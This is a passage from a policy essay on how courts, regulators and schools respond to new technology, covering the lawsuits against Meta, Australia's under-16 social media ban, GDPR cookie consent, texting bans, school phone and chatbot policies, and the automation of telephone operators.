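When a legislature doesn't act, courts can still apply old laws to a new product and make a company hand over its documents. In the United States, however, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes how the states suing Meta avoided this obstacle by challenging the design of its apps and its statements to the public rather than user posts. By August 2026, one federal judge in California had 3,137 related cases before her.

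New Mexico's case was the first to reach a jury. The state sued Meta in December 2023 under its Unfair Practices Act, which dates from 1967. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who had used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if they had been. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the penalty at the maximum of $5,000 each, or $375 million in total, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024.

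Meta's own research appears throughout the judgment. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. A document from June 2019 reported that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers". The trial thus helped detect harm, but only years after Meta had these figures.

The court's finding that problematic use is a cause of the youth mental health crisis deserves less weight as scientific evidence. It relies partly on expert testimony and on trends, such as a 16% rise in persistent sadness among the state's high school students from 2013 to 2023, and the objections to trends also apply in court. Civil courts also normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which is a reasonable standard for deciding who should pay.

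In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. New Mexico's public nuisance law generally doesn't allow damages, so the money had to go into a fund for mental health screening, treatment and education over five years. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up. The judge also limited minors to 90 hours a month on the platforms and ordered the platforms to carry warnings. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the changes had no deadline, covered only children in New Mexico and faced an appeal.

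Biedscheid did not order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendation algorithms, although the argument that the apps are addictive had focused mainly on them. He reasoned that Meta's competitors use these features too, so an order against Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. Unlike a court, which can bind only the companies before it, a legislature could bind Meta and its competitors at the same time.

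Other cases moved quickly once the first verdicts were in.

- In Los Angeles, a jury found on 25 March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The award was $6 million. The judge refused to overturn it, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta appealed in July.
- In May, before their case could reach trial, TikTok, Meta, Snap and YouTube agreed to pay a Kentucky school district $27 million.
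- On 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states.
- Tennessee, which had its own trial under way, also settled that month, according to Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*.
- Meta and then Snap settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, which ended it before it began (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

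The Oakland settlement requires Meta to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and check ages more strictly, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The $17 billion payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and the New Mexico jury's $375 million equals about 16 hours. The federal judge approved the deal, though Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes it as an agreement with the 29 states in the federal suit.

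Ortutay traces the federal suit to newspaper reports in 2021 about what Meta knew. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, five years after those reports and about 20 years after most online American teenagers had joined a social network. Going to court wasn't obviously faster than legislation, but it produced more documents and much larger payments. However, a settlement doesn't establish whether the design was illegal, so other app makers learn that lawsuits are expensive but not which features to avoid.

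### The case for waiting

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks the complaint that law lags behind technology is too crude. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separated four problems that a new technology can cause: it may allow conduct that calls for a new rule, make it unclear how an old rule applies, leave an old rule covering too much or too little, or leave an old rule without a purpose. Often none of these arises because existing law still applies, as it does when someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud. The judge Frank Easterbrook made a related point in 1996, when he compared "cyberlaw" to a course on the law of the horse, which would collect cases about horses and miss the general principles.

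The table supports, to a surprising extent, the view that existing laws can cover new technologies. In 2023, a New York court jailed a man for posting deepfakes of former classmates, although the state had no deepfake law at the time. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 under the GDPR, which the EU had written without chatbots in mind (OpenAI contested the fine). Washington State used campaign finance rules from the 1970s to make Facebook and Google pay over political adverts. A 1998 US law on children's data, passed before social networks were widely used, led to a $1 million penalty against one of them, Xanga, in 2006.

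Early rules can also be poorly suited to later products and uses. Washington banned texting while driving in 2007, but drivers were soon looking at maps and videos instead, and the state had to rewrite the law in 2017. If legislators had finished the AI Act a year sooner, keeping to the first draft, it would have been poorly suited to ChatGPT.

Bennett Moses's argument is weaker on enforcement, because a general law can cover a new technology without new legislation and still go unused until someone has evidence of a violation. New Mexico's consumer law was almost 40 years old when teenagers joined social networks in large numbers, and it presumably covered misleading claims from the start. Nobody used it against Meta's claims about children's safety until 2023, because the evidence was inside the company.

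How long legislators should wait before making a rule depends on how fast use of the technology grows. Suppose that another year without a rule does some harm, but what legislators learn in that year helps them avoid mistakes that would do four times as much. If harm grows in proportion to use and the value of learning stays the same, waiting makes sense only until use has doubled twice. That takes 16 months if use doubles every eight months, and four years if it doubles every two years. Slower growth gives legislators longer to get the rule right, provided that someone outside the company is collecting the evidence.

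## Whether the laws change behaviour

Even a well-worded law that took years to write reduces harm only if companies and people then act differently. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Three months later, most of the children who had accounts before the law still had one.

### Australia's under-16s

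eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed more than 4,000 children and their parents just before the law took effect and plans to follow them for two years. The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), cover 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered again in March or April. The share with their own account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch YouTube without logging in, or borrow someone else's account.

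eSafety surveyed the same children before and after the law, so it could track how each child's use changed. About 13% had an account before the law and none afterwards, but most of these children still used the platforms in some other way. Only 3% of all the children went from having an account to not using the restricted platforms at all, while 5% gained an account.

The survey has no comparison group, because the law applied to the whole country on the same day. The children were about four months older the second time, and more of them would normally have opened accounts by then, so the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the figures show. But some children may deny having an account they aren't supposed to have. Just over half of the families in the follow-up came from a panel that doesn't recruit at random, according to the Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age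 Evaluation* (2026).

Parents seem to think the law did more. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The ages differ, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it also rose from 23% to 33% after the law, so parents may have reported fewer accounts partly because some children had stopped telling them.

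Attitudes changed more than use did. The share of children who said most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought kids without it are missing out fell from 43% to 36%. This could reduce use later, since many people stay on a platform mainly because everyone else is there.

### Why the age checks failed

Most of the children who still had an account hadn't needed to get around an age check to keep it. Half of them told eSafety that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common reason, which 37% gave, was that their account listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

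Some of the false ages dated from before the law took effect. eSafety gives the example of a girl who signed up at 12 and claimed to be 14. Two years later she is 14, but her account lists her as 16. For years, platforms had accepted whatever birthday a child typed in, so their records already contained many such errors when the law began.

Where platforms did check, they often used software that estimates a person's age from a selfie. It can usually tell a 10-year-old from a 25-year-old, but it makes more mistakes with people close to 16. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take the test, in case they had entered the wrong age. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five. Rintoul reports in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* that one app allowed 24 attempts a day.

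Retries greatly increase a child's chance of passing. If the software wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67% after five attempts and 99.5% after 24. Attempts with the same face aren't really independent, so the true chance rises more slowly, but a child can vary the attempts by changing the lighting or putting on make-up.

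The platforms could have checked ages more strictly with the tools they had. Some owned software that infers a user's age from behaviour but chose not to use it to enforce this law. Others logged out all their Australian users and made them pass an outside age check before returning. The companies also had a year's notice. But a platform that checks strictly may lose teenagers to one that doesn't, and the share of children using Reddit, which the ban also covers, rose from 6.1% to 9.4%.

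### How much the early results prove

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to address the lack of a comparison group. They surveyed 408 adolescents before the law and three months after it, and used a regression discontinuity design to compare those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be much alike except that the law covers only the younger one.

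The estimated effect on daily use at the threshold was a fall of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. The result is therefore compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in daily use. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in the estimate. Some of those just over 16 were 15 when the law took effect and could have lost their accounts before their birthdays, which makes the comparison less reliable.

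The simpler figures are slightly more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger teenagers would otherwise have followed the older ones, the law reduced their daily use by 18 percentage points. I would treat this as a hint that the law worked, because the assumption is a big one, the older group had only about 100 people, and daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds barely changed. But the study doesn't establish that the ban had no effect, despite headlines such as eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026).

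Barnes and colleagues contrast their results with those from Britain, where visits to pornography sites fell by 30 to 50% after age checks began. VPN subscriptions also surged, so some of the people missing from the count were probably still visiting with their locations hidden.

eSafety warns against judging compliance by the companies' own totals of removed or restricted accounts. Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s in the law's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). All platforms together had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, although only about half of those children had an account. Many children had several, and some accounts were inactive.

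The government says the disappointing surveys came too early. eSafety says three months isn't long enough to assess the policy's intended outcomes. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in August that the aim was long-term cultural change (MLex, 2026). This is a fair point about mental health, which might take years to improve, but it's less convincing about accounts, because the platforms had to take reasonable steps from the first day.

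Communications Minister Anika Wells said that "big tech is failing to obey the laws", but by late May eSafety hadn't penalised any company. It had sent 23 legally binding demands for information to ten platforms. To win in court, it needs evidence of which steps a platform could have taken, what they would have cost and how well they would have worked, not just a list of children with accounts. The maximum penalty was A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), which Meta took in roughly every hour and a half in 2025.

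In June the Australian government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). In October, ten months into the under-16 social media ban, Wells announced plans to sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The News International, *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*, 2026).

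### Cookie banners that ignore the answer

European rules on consent to tracking have had much longer to work. Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, and regulators generally expect refusing to be as easy as accepting.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common consent tools. Only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. The researchers then showed different banners to 40 people. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment was small, but it helps explain why so many sites hid the button.

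Even a banner that appears to comply may not change what a site collects. In 2020, Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos examined what websites recorded after visitors made a choice, and reported at least one suspected violation on 54% of the 560 sites they tested in detail. In 2024, Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues reported the results of a similar, automated test on 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data even after a visitor refused. The software makes some errors in classifying what each cookie is for, but the true figure would have to be far lower to be reassuring. The two studies used different samples and tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether compliance improved or worsened between 2020 and 2024.

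The GDPR changed websites' behaviour at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the law took effect, this use fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the fall had disappeared overall and persisted only for advertising companies, which regulators had watched most closely. Websites seem to have cut back because they expected strict enforcement, then reversed the cuts when it didn't come.

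Enforcement was often slow. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram justified personalised advertising. Ireland's regulator, which handles Meta's cases because the company's European headquarters are there, announced the resulting fines, totalling €390 million, in January 2023.

France's regulator could act faster on cookies, because the separate cookie rule let it proceed without handing the case to Ireland. In January 2022 it announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. That April, Google began adding a button to reject all cookies. Even warnings can work when somebody has checked the site. In 2021 noyb used software to find faulty banners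 and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, which fixed 42% of the violations within a month.

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would require sites to let users refuse consent with a single click, and would bar sites from asking again for six months. Sites would also have to respect a choice that users set once in their browser, though media companies would be exempt from this. Checking whether a site meets these duties is easier than checking whether a person gave informed consent. However, the same package would narrow the definition of personal data, so users could get better consent banners but less protection for their data.

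### Texting at the wheel

Drivers reacted to texting bans much as websites reacted to the GDPR. In *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways* (2013), Rahi Abouk and Scott Adams used difference-in-differences to compare fatal crashes in US states with and without bans from 2007 to 2010. They focused on single-vehicle crashes with only the driver inside, since people are probably more likely to text when alone.

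Strong bans, which covered all drivers and let police stop a car for texting alone, reduced these crashes moderately. Weak bans had no clear benefit, and even the effect of strong bans faded within a few months. Abouk and Adams suggest that drivers responded to the announcement and then returned to their old habits. Perhaps drivers also noticed that the police rarely caught anyone, which would be another case of people learning how seriously to take a warning instead of how dangerous the activity is.

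Later studies are more favourable. Alva Ferdinand and colleagues (2014) estimated that bans allowing police to stop drivers for texting reduced traffic deaths by 3% between 2000 and 2010. In later work they linked bans to 7% fewer hospital admissions from crashes across 19 states and 4% fewer emergency department visits across 16. Because these figures are averages over years, they suggest that the effect does not disappear completely. But the studies cover different crashes and injuries, and states that ban texting may also do other things to make roads safer.

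In 2010 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, found that collision claims rose relative to those in nearby states after bans in three of the four states it examined. It suggested that drivers had begun to hold their phones lower to hide them from the police, which takes their eyes further from the road. I don't put much weight on an increase in three states, but the mechanism is plausible.

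Police enforcement affects how many drivers use hand-held phones. In 2010 and 2011, the US government paid for repeated waves of ticketing and advertising against hand-held phone use in Hartford, Connecticut, and Syracuse, New York. Although the law did not change, roadside observers saw the share of drivers holding a phone to their ear fall from 6.8% to 2.9% in Hartford and from 3.7% to 2.5% in Syracuse.

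The wording of a ban also affects enforcement. A police officer can see a phone in a driver's hand, but usually can't tell whether the driver is texting or looking at a map. In 2017 California, Oregon and Washington broadened their laws to deal with this. IIHS researchers found that rear-end crash rates then fell by 9% in Oregon and 11% in Washington relative to comparison states, but didn't fall in California. California's law prohibited "holding and using" a phone, which left more room for argument, and its fines were lower.

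### New York's hiring algorithms

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use software to score or rank job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

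For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such software and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and outsiders can't easily check. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 has a good reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, since publishing the figure could lead to a discrimination lawsuit.

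In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints are likely to be rare because applicants usually can't tell that software rejected them. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain, three-quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

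The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so fines for a full year could reach about $547,000. But if an employer has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost is under $5,500, and the audit may well cost more. Larger fines would help only if the city also found more violations.

### What time adds to enforcement

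A duty is easiest to enforce when an inspector can check it from outside, as with a phone in a driver's hand or a missing reject button. But a company can meet the visible requirement and ignore its purpose, like the websites whose reject button doesn't stop the tracking. A regulator then needs to see how the system works internally and to have staff who understand it. eSafety had the power to demand information about platforms' systems, but it still sought internal emails that might show what the companies knew and decided.

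A longer rollout helped with some of this by allowing time for better tools to develop. When Facebook opened to the public in 2006, regulators had no reliable software to estimate a child's age from a selfie, and researchers had no tool that could test 97,000 cookie banners.

However, the passage of time did not by itself bring more inspectors or higher fines. Australia proposed tougher penalties less than seven months after its social media ban began because the ban was visibly failing, not because teenagers had already used social media for 20 years. Delay can also give companies time to weaken a rule. New York postponed enforcement of Local Law 144 from January to July 2023 while employers and software makers commented on the details, and the final rules covered fewer tools than the law's wording had suggested.

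## Schools, phones and chatbots

School staff can enforce a rule more easily than a regulator can, because they see the pupils every day and can take away a phone without going to court. Schools have had to respond both to smartphones, which spread among teenagers over about fifteen years, and to ChatGPT, which any pupil with a web browser could try the week it came out. New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, responded to both, so its record allows a rough comparison.

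### New York's phone rules

New York City banned phones from its schools before the iPhone existed, and Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration began to enforce the ban strictly in 2006. Parents who wanted to reach their children while they travelled to and from school sued the city and lost. Pupils at schools with metal detectors often paid a dollar a day to leave their phones in a van outside, while many other schools ignored any phone that stayed out of sight. Mayor Bill de Blasio lifted the ban in March 2015, citing this unfairness and parents' wish to stay in touch, and let each school set its own rules.

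By then, 67% of Americans aged 13 to 18 owned a smartphone, according to survey figures cited in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025). So the city gave up its ban just as phones were becoming far more distracting than the ones it had banned. Eight years of gradual spread had accustomed families to constant contact, which made the ban harder to defend.

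In 2024 the schools chancellor, David Banks, prepared a new ban, but Mayor Eric Adams postponed it. In May 2025 New York State passed a law requiring a "bell-to-bell" ban, which keeps smartphones and other internet-connected devices away from pupils for the whole school day. Each school can choose how to store the phones, but it must give parents a way to reach their children and can't suspend a pupil just for using a phone. The ban took effect in September 2025, 18 years after the first iPhone and ten and a half years after the city lifted its own ban.

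Other states also acted within a short period. *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) reports that as recently as 2018, individual teachers mostly set the phone rules in American schools. Florida passed the first statewide law in 2023. By late 2025, 35 states had a law or policy on phones in schools, and 22 of them had adopted it that year. Claus von Zastrow of the Education Commission of the States told Education Week (2025) that Florida prompted other states to follow, and that the idea spread faster than education policies usually do.

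At least 40 states and the District of Columbia now ban or restrict phones during the school day (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). Counts differ because some laws only tell districts to write a policy. In March, Ballotpedia counted 33 states with bans but 41 with some law on phones in schools (*Kansas becomes thirty-third state to enact a K-12 cellphone ban*, 2026). Worldwide, a quarter of countries had a ban by 2023, and more than half had laws limiting pupils' phone use by 2026 (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of School Phone Bans*).

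### What the bans changed

Most of these governments acted before anyone had measured the effects of such a ban in American schools. Figlio told Chalkbeat (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025) that policy "far surpasses the available evidence".

He and Özek studied one of the ten largest American school districts, in Florida. The state banned phones only during lessons, but the district banned them all day, including at lunch. Every school had the ban, so the economists had no unaffected schools to use as a comparison. They used phone location data to compare normal school days with teacher-only days. Where the difference was large, pupils had probably been using their phones a lot, so the ban should have had a larger effect. They then compared those schools with the others before and after the ban.

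In the first year, suspensions rose by 12% relative to the comparison schools, and in-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30%. These effects mostly faded in the second year, when test scores improved. The average test-score gain over the period was 0.6 percentile points, enough to move a typical pupil past about six more pupils in every thousand. Unexcused absences also fell, which may explain nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools. Because the comparison schools also had the ban, the method probably understates the ban's benefits.

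Two larger studies looked at lockable pouches, which pupils carry all day but can open only at a magnetic base. Allcott and colleagues used the sales records of Yondr, the main supplier, to compare schools that adopted pouches with similar schools that didn't. Teachers in adopting schools said the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Phone activity recorded on school sites fell by only about 30% by the third year, but that figure includes adults' phones and some phones that were on but not in use. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and then came back down. Average test scores hardly changed, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. High schools gained slightly, especially in maths, while middle schools lost slightly.

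Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, followed 3.3 million individual pupils at 4,600 schools. They found that phone pouches raised growth in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.4th. They equate this gain to one or two weeks of extra teaching, or about half of the yearly decline in American scores before the pandemic.

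The two pouch studies' results for the first year nearly agree. The Harvard team's more exact figure, which Barshay gives as 0.0087, is just above the limit of 0.008. But if the extra growth continued, a pupil would be 0.026 standard deviations ahead after three years, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect near zero. The Harvard study measured growth from autumn to spring, and some of the gain might fade over the summer. Few schools have had pouches long enough for researchers to tell whether the gains accumulate.

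Barshay regards the gains as tiny. Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard researchers, told her that a pouch costs only about $25, so even a small gain is better value than tutoring, which costs thousands of dollars per pupil. Both can be right, but gains this small will not transform a child's marks.

Results from other countries vary more. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans* (Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, 2026) compared schools in Rio de Janeiro that had strict phone rules before a citywide ban with schools that didn't. Scores in the schools without strict rules rose by 0.06 standard deviations relative to the others, about six times the Harvard estimate for one year. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of English schools that found gains and one of Swedish schools that found none.

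The evidence on well-being conflicts too. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools for the SMART Schools study, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*. Twenty of the schools didn't allow recreational phone use. On a well-being scale from 14 to 70, pupils at these restrictive schools scored 0.48 points lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.05 points lower to 1.06 higher. The researchers had taken 3 points as the smallest difference that matters, so a worthwhile benefit looks unlikely. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones for 40 minutes less during school, but their use over the whole day wasn't clearly different, perhaps because they caught up at home.

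Allcott and colleagues, by contrast, found that well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the year schools introduced locked pouches, but was 0.16 above its expected level two years later. The upper end of the English study's interval is only about 0.12. But 16 of the 20 restrictive English schools told pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags, a much weaker measure than a locked pouch. The English study also compared schools at one point in time, so it can't rule out that schools with unhappier pupils were quicker to restrict phones.

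In both Florida and the pouch study, schools had a bad first year after the ban began, and then things improved. The years of unrestricted phone use beforehand don't seem to have shortened that adjustment.

### Blocking ChatGPT and unblocking it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 3 January 2023, New York City's education department had blocked it on school networks and devices, citing worries about learning and the accuracy of its answers. Schools could ask for access to teach about AI. The block did little to stop pupils using ChatGPT for homework, because they could open it at home or on their own phones.

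Banks reversed the decision four and a half months later, on 18 May. He wrote in Chalkbeat that the initial reaction had overlooked how generative AI could help pupils and teachers, and he promised schools examples and support.

The city didn't issue its first AI guidelines until March 2026, almost three years later. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) says they restricted nothing. Parents organised against the guidelines, and a majority of the City Council endorsed a pause. On 2 September, eight days before the school year began, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade (about age 14), covering nearly 600,000 children.

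The new policy is much more detailed than the block of 2023. High schools can try five approved tools with up to 50,000 pupils and must give two 45-minute lessons on AI a year. Teachers can plan lessons with AI but can't use it to grade work or to counsel a pupil in crisis. Companion chatbots are off limits in every grade. Los Angeles has also restricted pupils' use of AI, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

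The effect on classrooms is less clear. Officials said they were switching off AI features in 38 programs that schools already used, but didn't at first name the programs. They had also admitted to having little data on how much AI schools used, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Without a figure from before the moratorium, the city will struggle to show that the moratorium had any effect.

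### Policies, training and results

Surveys suggest that many other schools were also slow to follow up. During the 2023–24 school year, only 18% of American principals reported any guidance on AI. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND found that 45% had a school or district policy or guidance on it. Only 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity, and 35% of district leaders said they trained pupils to use AI, though over half of pupils were already using it for schoolwork. In autumn 2024, 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI, up from 23% a year earlier. The 2024 share was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. All these shares have probably risen since.

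UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, reported in September 2025 that 19% of the higher education institutions it surveyed had a formal AI policy and another 42% were developing guidance. In its 2023 survey of more than 450 schools and universities, fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance. The later survey left out schools, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of the trend.

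A school can adopt a policy on AI in essays while its teachers still set the same essays. There is less evidence that assessment has changed, and it comes mostly from universities. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students handwrite their exams, had risen over two years by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley. Many schoolteachers turned to software that tries to detect AI-written text, which lets them keep the old assignments but can lead them to accuse honest pupils. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested such detectors on English essays by non-native speakers and found that they wrongly flagged more than half.

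Whether a chatbot harms learning depends heavily on how pupils use it. In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those who practised maths with an ordinary one solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help avoided most of this harm. A school rule that allows or bans all chatbots does not distinguish between the two versions.

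The table separates what authorities announced from what schools did and what pupils gained.

| Stage | Phones | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Announced policy | New York's statewide ban: 18 years after the first iPhone | New York City's block: under 5 weeks after ChatGPT's release, lifted 4½ months later; moratorium after 3 years and 9 months |
| Changed practice | Less phone use within about a year of a school adopting pouches | Training for teachers in about half of US districts after 2 years |
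| Improved outcome | Very small gains in test scores, in some studies, within 1 or 2 years of a ban | No clear gain from school policies so far |

### What schools can and can't do alone

Schools were able to act early because they already had the authority. When Goodyear and colleagues looked for English schools to study in 2022, 1,245 of the 1,341 on their list already restricted phones, although no national law required it. A school can also solve part of the problem that keeps students on social media by putting everyone's phone in a pouch, so that no pupil misses messages that classmates are reading.

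But schools have this power mostly on their own grounds. A phone ban can work because the distraction it targets happens in school. A pupil who gets a chatbot to write an essay usually does it at home, so the school has to change the assignment or make pupils write it in class. That takes more work than a ban, and each subject needs a different solution.

Conflicting evidence makes it hard for a head teacher to justify an unpopular rule. The gains in test scores are so small that supporters and opponents can each find a study that supports their view, and the wider dispute over teenagers' mental health doesn't settle what a school should do. Schools with no comparison group can also mistake a difficult first year for failure and drop the rule too soon.

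Parents in New York have pushed both for and against technology in schools. In 2015 their wish to stay in touch with their children helped end the phone ban, and in 2026 their protests brought about the AI moratorium. Education Next's *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* reports that 56% of parents in a 2024 National Parents Union survey said pupils should sometimes be allowed to use phones at school, while 83% of teachers in a union survey that year supported bans lasting the whole school day. Although a school can overrule parents for a while, a mayor who wants their votes may be unwilling to do so.

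Schools also depend on devices they bought for teaching. Allcott and colleagues point out that pupils without phones may turn to videos or social media on their laptops. According to Hidalgo, New York's 2026 policy recommends a daily maximum of 30 minutes on individual screens for pupils in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes for those in grades 6 to 8, but these limits aren't binding. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that pupils will still take assessments on computers. The policy also exempts e-books and coding. AI makes this dependence more awkward because a software company can add a chatbot to a program that a school already uses for reading lessons.

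### Whether the slow arrival helped

Schools now deal with phones better than with chatbots, but this doesn't seem to be because phones arrived slowly. New York had a strict phone rule at the start, dropped it as smartphones spread, and restored a version of it only after other states had acted. The best American evidence came from schools that restricted phones, mostly after 2022, rather than from the fifteen years in which pupils got used to them. Researchers had experimental evidence on how chatbots affect learning within two years of ChatGPT's release, partly because its sudden arrival made the question urgent.

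The city's hasty 2023 block on chatbots was poorly designed, but the city corrected it within months. Its more relaxed approach to phones lasted ten years. If the American estimates are right, that delay did little harm to the average pupil's test scores, so acting late on phones may not have been a serious mistake. Acting late on chatbots could do more harm if the Turkish results hold elsewhere.

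One city's experience can't isolate the effect of rollout speed. Chatbots can do a pupil's homework, which phones mostly can't, so schools would probably have found chatbots harder to deal with even if they had spread slowly. The two responses also influenced each other. Mamdani announced the AI moratorium together with the limits on laptops and tablets, and parents who had watched schools struggle with phones may have been less willing to wait for evidence about AI.

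## Workers whose jobs are automated in stages

OpenAI argues for a gradual transition partly because it would give the economy time to adapt, which largely means giving workers time to move out of jobs that machines can do. American telephone companies took about sixty years to automate the work of telephone operators, one of the country's most common jobs for women. Economists have traced what happened to the women who were operators and to those who would have become operators next.

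### From switchboard to dial

In 1920 most American callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women had this job. Turnover was high, so perhaps 15% of such women born around 1900 held it at some point.

Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls. Turning a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's records and old newspapers to date the change in each city. AT&T, which ran most of the network, had 32% of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but didn't finish until 1978. Large cities generally changed first because manual switching became very costly as a network grew, while small cities could wait. AT&T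 wasn't spreading out the change to spare its workers. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, put the whole process at nearly a century, counting from the invention of the technology.

The change was gradual for the country but sudden for each smaller city. After two or three years of preparation, engineers took minutes to disconnect the switchboards and connect the machines. The number of young operators in the city immediately fell by 50 to 80%.

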